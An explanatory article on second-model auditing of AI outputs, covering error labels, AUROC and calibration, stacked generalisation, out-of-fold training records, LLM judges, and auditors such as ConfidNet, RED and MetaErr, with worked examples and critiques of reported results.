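# Second-model auditing of AI outputs against reference judgements

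## What a second-model audit is

A second-model audit uses one machine-learning model to check the outputs of another. It suits an organisation that runs a model on many cases (a classifier that sorts messages, say, or a language model that answers questions) but has the right answers for only some of them. For those cases, staff record whether the model's output matches the right answer. They then train a second model on these records to estimate the chance of an error in each new output, so that people can focus their checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

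The model under inspection is the *base model* and the second model is the *auditor*. Researchers have not settled on a word for the auditor, and their papers use *meta-model*, *meta-classifier*, *assessor*, *correctness model* and *error detector* for much the same thing. Most of the uses they propose are ones where a wrong output would be far worse than the extra work of checking it. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) mentions a diagnostic system that calls in a doctor when its diagnosis is likely to be wrong, and a car that slows down when its pedestrian detector is likely to fail.

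### The definition

Let $f$ be the base model, $x$ an input and $f(x)$ the output. For some inputs there is also a *reference judgement* $y$, the answer that counts as correct. Comparing the two gives the *error label*:

$$e = 1 \text{ if } f(x) \neq y, \qquad e = 0 \text{ if } f(x) = y.$$

Developers train the auditor $g$ to estimate the probability of an error,

$$g(x, f(x), z) \approx P(e = 1 \mid x, f(x), z),$$

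where $z$ stands for whatever else the auditor receives. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy, which comes to $-\log g$ for each wrong output and $-\log(1-g)$ for each right one, averaged over the training cases. If the auditor gives 0.7 to an output that was in fact wrong, the loss on that case is 0.36; if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Confident misses therefore weigh heavily in training. The training cases should be ones that $f$ did not itself learn from, since a model makes unusually few errors on those, and this requirement goes back to an older technique, stacked generalisation.

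*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) gives nearly the same definition and uses an ensemble of decision trees to audit a classifier whose internals are inaccessible. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, use the same error label for classifiers of tweets and product reviews. Totakura and Chakraborty reverse the label, so that 1 marks a correct output, and Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, likewise estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Whether the label marks errors or correct outputs makes no substantive difference. When the base model outputs a quantity rather than a category, Totakura and Chakraborty suggest using the absolute error, $|y - f(x)|$, as the target.

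Designs differ most in what $g$ receives. Some auditors do not receive the output. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) reserves the word *assessor* for a model that uses the input and a description of the base model to predict, before the base model runs, how well it will do on a case. Outside auditors can build an assessor because it needs no access to the base model's workings. It can also be small. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes one that is an ordinary random forest, whose main input is ratings of what each task demands.

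Most auditors of language models receive both the question and the answer. The extra material $z$ can vary widely. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), the auditor's input is the probability the base classifier assigned to each possible category. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), it is the base model's internal activity, recorded as the model produced its answer.

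### Six outputs and the measures they illustrate

In an invented example, a shop's base model sorts customers' messages into delivery, refund and fault. A clerk has supplied reference labels for six messages. An auditor model, trained on several thousand earlier messages, has scored the same six without access to the clerk's labels.

| | Message ($x$) | Output $f(x)$ | Reference $y$ | Error label $e$ | Auditor's score $g$ |
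|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Where is my parcel?" | delivery | delivery | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | "The kettle arrived cracked." | delivery | fault | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | "I want my money back." | refund | refund | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | "You charged me twice." | refund | refund | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | "It won't switch on." | fault | fault | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | "It still hasn't come, cancel it." | delivery | refund | 1 | 0.40 |

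The base model is wrong on two of the six messages, so the *base error rate* is one third. Suppose the shop flags every output with a score above 0.5, which are messages 2 and 4. *Recall* is the share of errors that the auditor flags, here one of two, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are errors, also one of two. Message 4 is a *false alarm*, a correct output that the auditor flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the auditor flags, here one of four. Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate all depend on the threshold. At 0.3, the auditor would also have caught the error in message 6.

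Accuracy alone is a poor measure of an auditor. If the base model errs on 5% of cases, an auditor that never flags anything is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the auditor ranks a random wrong output as more suspect than a random right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has two wrong outputs and four right ones, which make eight pairs. Message 2 scores higher than all four right outputs, and message 6 scores higher than all of them except message 4, so the auditor ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. (Papers whose auditors score correctness instead count the pairs in which the right output scores higher, which gives the same number.) A high AUROC can still overstate how well an auditor detects errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection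 in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates comparisons across questions, where an auditor can do well just by recognising hard questions, from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where recognising hard questions doesn't help.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20 of 100 outputs with a score of 0.2 should be wrong. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is ideally zero. It groups the scores into bins and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, giving more weight to bins with more outputs.

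A confidence score can be well calibrated but still poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to estimate whether seven other models' answers were right, and tested it on 1,953 responses to questions that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.863 and its ECE 0.107. The paper also used a curve fitted to known outcomes to correct the answering models' verbal confidence estimates. The corrected estimates matched accuracy almost perfectly on average, with an ECE of 0.009, but their AUROC was only 0.644, so they were not much use for picking out the errors.

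### Neighbouring methods

Many base models already score their own outputs. A classifier assigns each category a probability, and a language model will state a percentage on request. This *confidence* comes from $f$ itself and requires no reference labels, whereas the auditor's score comes from a record of where $f$ went wrong. On the Pinocchio test set, uncorrected stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610, far below the auditor. An outside model does not always do better than the base model's own confidence. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a deliberately simple outside classifier matched or beat the model's sampled confidence on only three of six benchmarks.

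For image classifiers, an auditor may rank outputs only slightly better than the classifier's own confidence does. Totakura and Chakraborty trained a weak classifier that was right on 64.08% of small photographs, then measured its accuracy on the 70% of images that each method trusted most. Accuracy was 90.87% when images were ranked by the classifier's own top probability and 91.51% when they were ranked by the auditor. Their table should be read with some caution, because it also reports 92.54% for the two methods combined. That figure cannot be right, because 64.08 correct images in every 100 can make up at most 91.5% of any 70.

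A *vote* among several models also needs no reference labels. The auditor puts the same question to all of them and distrusts the answer when they disagree. But models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both miss a question, they pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random picking would give a third. The overlap was stronger among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 there, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

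Votes among judges have the same weakness. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), one system was significantly better than another under a test that treated each judge's vote as independent, but not under a test that allowed for shared errors. An auditor can still use votes by including them in $z$, and the training record then determines how much weight to give an agreement.

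A language model that is merely *prompted to judge* looks the most like an auditor. It gets an instruction such as "is this answer correct?" but no training on the base model's past errors. Hayes and colleagues tested such a judge, and its AUROC was 0.532, barely above chance. Their trained auditor did better, but a small part of its lead came from also receiving the names of the benchmark and the answering model; without those, its AUROC was 0.813. Prompting worked much better when Xiao and colleagues audited a small Llama model's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It gave an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.890 for an auditor trained on the records of eight models. Training improved calibration far more, reducing ECE from 0.219 to 0.023.

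An untrained judge also tends to miss mistakes that it shares with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Other judges are given the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict of such a judge as $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$, where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reference and $c$ the candidate answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 models pick the better of two responses and found that a reference raised average agreement with human annotators from 73.7% to 79.1%. But such a judge only works on cases that already have a reference, and those cases don't need an auditor.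 In a second-model audit, it is instead used earlier, to make the error labels. Xiao and colleagues, in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, graded free-form answers this way, giving a judge three differently worded prompts and keeping only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed.

A judge also does not always follow the reference. Lee and colleagues swapped correct references for wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the references they were given. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen swaps, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

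Finally, some audits estimate only an *overall error rate*. Rammouz and colleagues train an error predictor as defined above, then estimate the base model's accuracy in a new domain by subtracting the share of outputs the predictor flags from one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) incorporates a judge's known rates of correct and mistaken approvals into the estimate of a model's performance. An overall estimate can be accurate even when some individual judgements are wrong, because false alarms and missed errors can cancel out. The shop's auditor flagged two of the six messages, and the base model got two wrong, so the estimated error rate was exact even though the auditor raised one false alarm and missed one error. That estimate could be enough for a manager deciding whether to keep the base model, but it wouldn't satisfy the customer who wrote message 6.

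### The argument for trusting an audit

If the auditor gives a new output a low score, the shop may let it through unread. This is justified only if four premises all hold.

1. The reference labels are right often enough. An error label records that the base model and the reference disagree, which is not quite the same as an error. Another clerk might have filed message 6 under delivery, and $e$ would then have been 0. An auditor trained on one clerk's labels estimates the chance of a disagreement with that clerk, and a test against labels from the same clerk will not bring the difference to light.

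2. The errors are predictable from what the auditor receives. If they fell at random with respect to $x$, $f(x)$ and $z$, the best possible auditor would give every output the same score, the base error rate. It would be perfectly calibrated and its AUROC would be 0.5.

3. New outputs resemble the outputs in the training record. The shop may start selling furniture, or replace the base model with a newer one whose mistakes are different. Hayes and colleagues warn users that their released auditor may be miscalibrated on new kinds of data, and advise them to try it first on a labelled sample from the intended use.

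4. People act sensibly on the verdicts. A threshold that flags more messages than the clerks can read, or a clerk who glances at a flagged message and waves it through, leaves the customer no better off, however good the scores were.

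## Stacked generalisation and predictions on unseen cases

The idea of training one model on another's mistakes dates from the early 1990s. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes collecting a model's predictions on cases the model has not learned from, pairing them with the right answers, and training another model on the result. Wolpert wanted to make predictions more accurate rather than to check them, but auditors still depend on this procedure.

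### Two levels of learning

Wolpert calls the original labelled cases *level-0* data and the models that learn from them level-0 models. Suppose there are $m$ cases and $N$ models, $G_1$ to $G_N$. Remove case $i$, train all the models on the remaining cases, written $D_{-i}$, and ask each one for a prediction on the case you removed. The predictions become the inputs of a new training example, and its target is the right answer $y_i$:

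$$\big(G_1(D_{-i};\,x_i),\ \dots,\ G_N(D_{-i};\,x_i)\big)\ \longrightarrow\ y_i$$

Repeating this for every case gives $m$ examples, the *level-1* data, from which a level-1 model learns. The level-0 models then train again on all $m$ cases, and the level-1 model turns their predictions for a new question into a final answer.

Model selection by cross-validation and simple averaging are both special cases of stacked generalisation. In model selection, the level-1 model copies whichever input had the smallest error on the level-1 data. In averaging, it takes the mean of its inputs regardless of the data. Wolpert calls both level-1 models "extraordinarily dumb" and expects better results from one that can learn.

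He tested this on a reading-aloud task, predicting the sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. Each of three level-0 models received only one letter, either the third, fourth or fifth. On 2,189 test windows, they were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, respectively. Cross-validation would have picked the model that received the middle letter. A level-1 model that used all three predictions was right 88% of the time, because the neighbouring letters often determine how the middle one is pronounced.

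### One model and its errors

The scheme also works with a single model $G$, in a version close to an audit. The level-1 target is now the model's error, $G(D_{-i};\,x_i) - y_i$, instead of the right answer. The level-1 inputs are the question and the vector between it and its nearest neighbour in the training data, since many models do worse when the nearest known case is far away. For a new question, $G$ makes a prediction and the level-1 model estimates its error. To be conservative, Wolpert subtracts only half of that estimate from the prediction.

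His base model for this experiment simply joined the dots with straight lines. He drew 1,000 random cubic curves, and for each one gave the model 100 points to learn from and 100 to predict. On average, the base model's squared error was 1.93 times that of the corrected version. On quadratic curves, the average ratio reached 50 with some settings, for a reason that is easy to derive. If the true curve is $ax^2 + bx + c$, a straight line between neighbouring points $x_1$ and $x_2$ misses it at $q$ by exactly

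$$-a\,(q-x_1)(q-x_2).$$

For these curves, the level-1 inputs were the two distances $q-x_1$ and $q-x_2$, so the level-1 model only had to learn to multiply them. This made the errors predictable by construction. The curves were also smooth and the data free of noise, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much to expect on messier tasks.

Wolpert adds that a level-1 model predicting one model's error can also take other models' predictions as inputs. Auditors do this when their input includes a vote among several models.

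A level-1 model can also reduce accuracy. In one of his toy cases, the base model is right 70% of the time whatever it predicts, and when a given prediction is wrong, the right answer is always the same. The best policy is always to accept the prediction. If the level-1 model has only three past examples of a given prediction, his formula gives a 21.6% chance that most of them were wrong, in which case the level-1 model overrules the base model. Accuracy falls from 70% to about 61%. With 25 examples, the chance of a misleading majority is below 2%. He therefore recommends a smooth level-1 model that draws on many cases at once. An auditor with a very short record of errors can likewise do worse than one with no record.

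### Correcting answers and flagging them

Stacking usually replaces an answer, whereas an auditor only scores it, which is often easier. An auditor can learn that "delivery" is a risky output for messages about broken goods without learning where each of those messages belongs. This difference disappears when there are only two categories, because an output that is probably wrong can be switched to the other one. With 37 categories, a flag still leaves 36 candidates. For numerical outputs, an estimate of the signed error $G(x) - y$ can be used to correct the prediction, but an estimate of the absolute error, the target Totakura and Chakraborty suggest, can only indicate that the prediction may be far off.

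A stack also needs base models of different types, according to Wolpert, because a model whose predictions duplicate another's adds nothing. An auditor, by contrast, can work with one base model.

### Building the training record

Leave-one-out requires training the base model once for every labelled case, which is out of the question for a large model. The usual version divides the cases into $K$ parts, or *folds*. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, describe it for classifiers. With the error label as the target, it produces an auditor like this:

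1. Shuffle the labelled cases and divide them into $K$ folds of nearly equal size.
2. Set one fold aside, train the base model on the others, and run it on the fold you set aside. Its outputs there are *out-of-fold predictions*.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every case has one out-of-fold prediction.
4. Compare each prediction with its reference label to get the error label $e$.
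5. Train the auditor on the inputs, the out-of-fold predictions and the error labels.
6. Train the base model afresh on all the labelled cases. This version goes into use, and the auditor scores its outputs.

With 10,000 cases and ten folds, each temporary base model learns from 9,000 cases and predicts the other 1,000. The whole procedure trains the base model eleven times and the auditor once.

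Each temporary model learned from a tenth less data than the model that goes into use, so it will typically make slightly more errors. Wolpert points to a more serious mismatch for models that rely heavily on the nearest known cases. Removing a case changes which neighbours the model uses, so the record can contain errors that the full model would not make. He therefore included the nearest neighbour among the level-1 inputs.

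Many base models, including most language models, are already trained when the developer gets them. The developer then doesn't need folds for the base model, only labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on. These cases can be hard to identify if the model was trained on much of the web.

### Why a model's own training cases mislead

Suppose a base model is right on 99% of the cases it trained on and 85% of new ones. If a developer runs the finished model on its own 10,000 labelled training cases, the auditor's record will contain 100 errors, whereas out-of-fold predictions would have supplied about 1,500.

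The 100 errors are also unrepresentative. The model still got these cases wrong after training on the answers, and many of them will have a mistaken label or contradict another case. In use, the auditor will mostly face errors on unusual wordings and rare categories, which are missing from its record because the model memorised the answers to such cases in training.

The base model's confidence becomes misleading as well. The figures below are invented but add up to the totals above.

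| Base model's top probability | Own training cases | Errors among them | New cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 9,800 | 20 (0.2%) | 7,500 | 450 (6%) |
| 0.9 or below | 200 | 80 (40%) | 2,500 | 1,050 (42%) |

An auditor trained on the model's own training cases estimates that confident outputs are wrong once in 500, but on new cases they are wrong about once in 17. If the developer accepts every output with an estimated error probability below 1%, 450 errors are accepted without review, 30% of the total. An auditor trained on out-of-fold predictions would have given those outputs an error probability of about 6%, so the developer would not have accepted them under the same rule.

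In this example, the leak does not harm the ranking. Both auditors rate the less confident outputs as more suspect, so they have the same AUROC, and only the calibration and thresholds are wrong. An auditor with richer inputs could also rank outputs worse, by learning quirks of the 100 leftover errors. The developer would need to test it on cases that neither model has trained on, because more of the base model's training cases would not expose the problem.

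### What the second level should receive

Wolpert called the choice of level-1 inputs and level-1 model a "black art". Ting and Witten tested both choices on ten datasets. Their base models were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence. For the level-1 model, they tried the same three methods and linear regression, giving each either the categories the base models predicted or the probabilities they assigned to each category. They compared the results with those of the best single base model, as chosen by cross-validation.

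Linear regression on probabilities came out clearly ahead, beating the yardstick on nine datasets and tying on the tenth. For each category $\ell$ it computes a weighted sum,

$$LR_\ell(x) = \sum_k \alpha_{k\ell}\, P_{k\ell}(x),$$

where $P_{k\ell}(x)$ is the probability that base model $k$ gives to category $\ell$, and it picks the category with the largest sum. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 cases, the best single model had an error rate of 25.0%. Linear regression brought it down to 23.2% with bare predictions and 20.7% with probabilities.

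Probabilities did not help every second-level method. The decision tree did better with predictions alone on eight of the ten datasets, and with probabilities it did worse than the baseline on seven. Ting and Witten suggest that a weighted sum is a simple way to combine confidence, while a tree must split each probability into ranges and models interactions that aren't useful. They tested single trees, so the result may not hold for the large tree ensembles common in auditors today. They also predicted categories rather than errors.

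The amount of data also mattered. Linear regression beat the yardstick by a statistically significant margin only on the four largest datasets, all with more than 3,000 cases. In a separate comparison on two small datasets, of 214 and 351 cases, stacking did worse than two other ways of combining models. Its error rate on the smaller dataset was 28.4%, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for the other two. The paper attributes this to the poor estimates that cross-validation gives on so little data.

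In *Stacked Regressions*, Breiman (1996) combined base models that predict quantities, choosing their weights by least squares on cross-validated predictions and requiring the weights to be non-negative. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions, and without this constraint least squares can give them large weights of opposite sign that fit noise. According to Ting and Witten, Breiman found the constraint crucial for beating the best single predictor. In Ting and Witten's own classification tests, removing it barely changed the error rates but made the weights harder to interpret.

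A later version of stacked generalisation, the *super learner*, is a weighted combination of many candidate methods. In *Super Learner*, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard based it on theoretical results about cross-validation. *Conditional Super Learner* (2019) summarises the main result, which is that as the sample grows, choosing by cross-validation does as well as an oracle that knows which candidate is best, provided the number of candidates grows no faster than a polynomial in the sample size. The guarantee covers only the candidates considered, so if none of the candidate auditors can tell right outputs from wrong ones, the one that cross-validation picks will be useless too.

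### What hidden states add to a stack

Researchers still use the scheme for language models. Many error detectors rely on a model's *hidden states*, the vectors of internal activity it computes while producing an answer, and their developers usually report how well hidden states work alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked how much hidden states add when an auditor already has the prompt, the answer and the probabilities that came with it. Their study appeared in October 2026 but uses two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

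Both tasks concern computer security. In the recall task, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier in a public catalogue. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, so a real but incorrect identifier passes. Qwen invented identifiers in 8% of 8,664 responses. The other task is multiple choice, and Qwen got 18% of 1,750 questions wrong.

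The researchers sorted the output-side information into five blocks:

- the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter)
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
- signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the prompt

Each block has its own logistic regression (a level-0 model), and a further logistic regression (the level-1 model) combines the five scores. The language model stays fixed throughout.

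Each of five outer folds serves once as the test set. The other four are divided into three inner folds, and the block models score each inner fold after training on the other two. The combining model learns only from these out-of-fold scores. The block models then train again on all four outer folds and score the test fold. Without the inner folds, a block model that had memorised its training answers would look more reliable than it is and receive too much weight. All responses to the same prompt stay in one fold.

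To measure what hidden states add, Li and colleagues gave the combining model one more column, the score of a logistic regression trained on hidden states, and changed nothing else. The gain is the difference in AUROC:

| Model and task | Five blocks | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
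| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero, so hidden states did carry some extra information. They added the least on the recall task, almost nothing, even though their AUROC alone was highest there, at 0.944. The five blocks had already reached 0.989 on that task, which left at most 0.011 to gain. Most of that performance came from the identifier, which gave 0.983 alone.

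The gain from hidden states also depends heavily on the strength of the comparison. Removing the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice stack raised the hidden-state gain from 0.029 to 0.257 but lowered the final AUROC from 0.849 to 0.825. Llama usually explains its choice at length, and including those explanations in the text block cut its gain from 0.060 to 0.039. A large gain from hidden states may therefore only mean that the auditor lacked evidence it could have obtained more easily. Stacking can also lower the score. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation signals alone scored 0.826, slightly more than the five blocks together.

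Out-of-fold predictions protect an auditor only if the folds separate whatever it could memorise. Splitting the recall data by prompt does not ensure this, because different prompts can produce the same identifier. An identifier in the test fold has often appeared in training with its error label, so a regression can memorise which identifiers are fake. Li and colleagues tried to keep every identifier within a single fold, but shared prompts and identifiers tied 99.2% of the responses into one group. They therefore have no estimate of how well their stack would detect a fake identifier it had not been trained on. In a related test, they divided the identifiers into five sets, tested on one set at a time and redefined the error labels to match. The five blocks' AUROC fell to 0.809, and hidden states added 0.029. The tasks are not strictly comparable, but the drop is consistent with the suspicion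 that memorising identifiers accounts for much of the 0.989.

### A detector trained on in-sample outputs

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, from May 2026, trained its error detector on the probabilities that the base model assigned to its own training images, rather than on out-of-fold predictions. The base model is an image classifier, tested on cat and dog breeds, skin lesions and prostate tissue, and the detector is an ensemble of decision trees. When the detector flags an output, another model predicts whether the error is severe, such as classifying a malignant lesion as benign. If so, the system switches to the most probable category in the other group, which in this example is the most probable malignant category.

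The paper compares the detector with a baseline that flags any output whose top probability is below the average. It reports precision and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), from which the other figures for both methods can be calculated.

| Images | Base error rate | Share the detector flags | Detector: precision / recall | Baseline: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 23% | 11% | 62% / 28% | 51% / 76% |
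| Skin lesions | 21% | 12% | 67% / 39% | 45% / 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 32% | 6% | 49% / 10% | 48% / 54% |

The detector's F1 is below the baseline's on all three datasets. On the prostate images its accuracy is 68.28%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 68.43%.

The full system still improved on the classifier. On skin lesions, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5% and severe errors fell from 220 to 145. But the entire reduction was in benign lesions called malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. Malignant lesions called benign, the errors that could leave a cancer untreated, rose from 67 to 70. In the prostate results, however, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

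One would expect a detector trained on a record with too few errors to flag too few outputs. The paper instead presents the low flagging rate as deliberate caution, since a false alarm can lead the system to change a correct answer. Its results don't show which explanation is right, because it reports neither the classifier's accuracy on its own training images nor a comparison with out-of-fold training. The paper also gives no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the detector ranks outputs worse than the baseline or merely uses a stricter threshold. The cat and dog test photographs came from the web rather than from the training collection, which may also have hurt the detector. Retraining the detector on out-of-fold probabilities and testing it on the same images would show how much of the missing recall is due to the leak.

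## Models that predict whether an answer is right

A developer with labelled cases that the base model did not learn from must still decide what the auditor should predict and what input it should receive. The simplest auditors predict an error label, which marks each output as right or wrong. This label treats a narrow miss the same as an output that gave the right answer almost no probability, so several researchers have tried more detailed targets.

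### What the auditor predicts

Most neural classifiers use a final step called a *softmax* to compute a probability for each category, then output the category with the highest probability. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière and colleagues proposed ConfidNet, an auditor that predicts the probability the base model gave to the *true* category.

Suppose the shop's base model files two messages about broken kettles under delivery. It gives delivery 0.48 and fault 0.42 for one message, and delivery 0.95 and fault 0.03 for the other. Both error labels are 1, but ConfidNet's targets are the fault scores, 0.42 and 0.03. A target above one half means the output was right, because no other category can have scored higher. With $K$ categories, a target below $1/K$ means the output was wrong, because some other category must have scored more than $1/K$.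 In use, the true category is unknown, so ConfidNet can only estimate its probability. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the guarantees don't necessarily hold for the estimate.

Another reviewer doubted that the new target was much of an improvement. ConfidNet did only about 0–2% better on three datasets than an auditor trained on plain right/wrong labels, and the reviewer wrote that this difference was not statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. After the authors replied, the reviewer voted to accept the paper but suggested that they present any explanation of the gain as conjecture.

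Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, train an auditor to correct the base model's confidence. Their method, RED, sets $c = 1$ for a right output and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, and subtracts the top probability $\hat c$ to get the *residual*:

$$r = c - \hat c.$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong output has a residual of −0.9 and a right one has a residual of 0.1. RED predicts the residual for a new output and adds it to the confidence, so a low total means the output may be wrong.

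RED makes this prediction with a *Gaussian process*, a method that compares a new case with the training cases and gives a variance along with its estimate. RED compares both the input and the softmax probabilities. If a new case resembles none of the training cases in either respect, the variance is large and the predicted residual is close to zero, so RED's score stays close to the base model's own confidence.

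Qiu and Miikkulainen ranked eight methods on 125 public datasets, with 1 as the best rank. By AUROC, RED had an average rank of 1.65, and the base model's top probability, used without an auditor, had 2.80. Two auditors that are ordinary neural networks ranked much lower. ConfidNet averaged 5.97, and Introspection-Net, which predicts right or wrong from the classifier's raw scores, averaged 5.71. A Gaussian process without RED's additions averaged 6.24, so using a Gaussian process does not by itself explain RED's lead. Average ranks don't show how large the differences in AUROC were, and RED's own developers made the comparison.

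RED also trains on the base model's training and validation cases, which can cause the leakage that out-of-fold predictions prevent. Its design probably limits the effect, because if the classifier is right and almost certain on its training cases, the residuals are close to zero and RED learns to change the confidence very little.

When the base model predicts a quantity or marks out a region of an image, the size of the error also matters. For regions, Totakura and Chakraborty suggest *intersection over union* as the target. This is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

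Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether an auditor of numerical predictions should train on the same error measure that its users care about. They used ten datasets and built 255 base models for each. They trained one auditor directly on the users' measure and another on a substitute, whose predictions they converted back to the users' measure. They compared how well the two auditors ranked new cases by error.

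An auditor trained on signed errors ($\hat y - y$) ranked absolute errors worse on all ten datasets than one trained on absolute errors. This is probably because auditors' predictions tend towards the average. If a base model is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, the best estimate of its signed error is 0, and so is the absolute value of that estimate, although every prediction is off by 10.

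The best substitute was a *logistic error*, which levels off as errors grow:

$$L = \frac{2}{1+e^{-B|\hat y-y|}} - 1, \qquad B = \frac{\ln 3}{\text{mean absolute error}}.$$

An error of average size has $L = 0.5$, one three times as large has $L = 0.93$, and one ten times as large has $L$ just below 1. Under squared error, the largest of these would count 100 times as much as the average one. Across the ten datasets, auditors trained on the logistic error had eight more wins than losses at ranking cases by squared error, and three more at ranking them by absolute error. The researchers suggest that the largest errors are often outliers that no auditor could anticipate, and that training on squared error gives them too much weight. The comparison used only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the converted error sizes were accurate.

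They ran a similar test on ten classification datasets. The best training target was the logarithm of ConfidNet's target, which is the probability given to the true category. Training on this logarithm often beat training directly on two other scores based on the same probability. The test did not include a plain right/wrong label, so it does not settle the dispute over ConfidNet.

### What the auditor receives

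An auditor can work from the input alone. In MetaErr, Totakura and Chakraborty's system, the auditor is an image network that receives only the photograph. It learns from the base model's results on a held-out "probe set" and can then score a photograph without running the base model. This saves money if the base model is expensive, but the score cannot reflect anything unusual about the output.

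MetaErr is a clear example of the design, but its reported results are too good to rely on. The 92.54% reported for the combined method is impossible, and it is not the only problem. If the base accuracy is $a$ and the *coverage* (the share of outputs accepted without further review) is $c$, accuracy on the accepted images cannot exceed $a/c$. A method reaches that limit only if it ranks practically every right output above every wrong one. The table compares the limit with the reported accuracies on small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10), small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) and house-number digits (SVHN).

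| Images | Base accuracy | Coverage | Highest possible accuracy | Ranked by top probability | Ranked by MetaErr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.08% | 80% | 80.10% | 78.76% | 80.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.16% | 30% | 77.20% | 76.19% | 77.19% |
| SVHN | 19.55% | 30% | 65.17% | 63.19% | 65.19% |

MetaErr matches the limit almost exactly on all three datasets, and even the base model's own confidence comes close. The CIFAR-100 classifier is wrong on more than three quarters of the images, yet the most confident fifth of its outputs reportedly contains no errors. Another baseline in the paper has an accuracy of 59.89% on CIFAR-100 at 40% coverage, above the limit of 57.90%. These figures cannot all describe the same set of outputs, so they are weak evidence for MetaErr.

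Another experiment in the paper tested MetaErr indirectly, by using it to choose which of a classifier's own labels for new images to keep for further training. MetaErr was itself trained on half of the human-labelled images. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the final classifier was right on 47.42% of test images, compared with 45.55% for the best rival method. With only 500 labelled images, it was right on 16.95%, compared with 17.01% for the best rival.

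Other auditors receive the base model's probabilities or the activity of its internal layers. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2018) compares the two. The *black-box* auditor receives the final probability for every category. The *white-box* auditor also uses the earlier layers. Each layer has a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that predicts the category from that layer alone, and the auditor receives all the probes' predictions.

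The researchers divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the auditor and 10,000 for tuning. They ran one condition with clean labels and another with 30% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, which cut the base model's accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The test labels were clean in both conditions. A harder test added CIFAR-100 images, and the base model was wrong on all of these because their categories do not occur in CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC of each method, with ensembles of decision trees as the auditors.

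| Source of the score | Clean labels | Clean labels, unfamiliar images added | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, unfamiliar images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, no auditor | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Black-box auditor | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| White-box auditor | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
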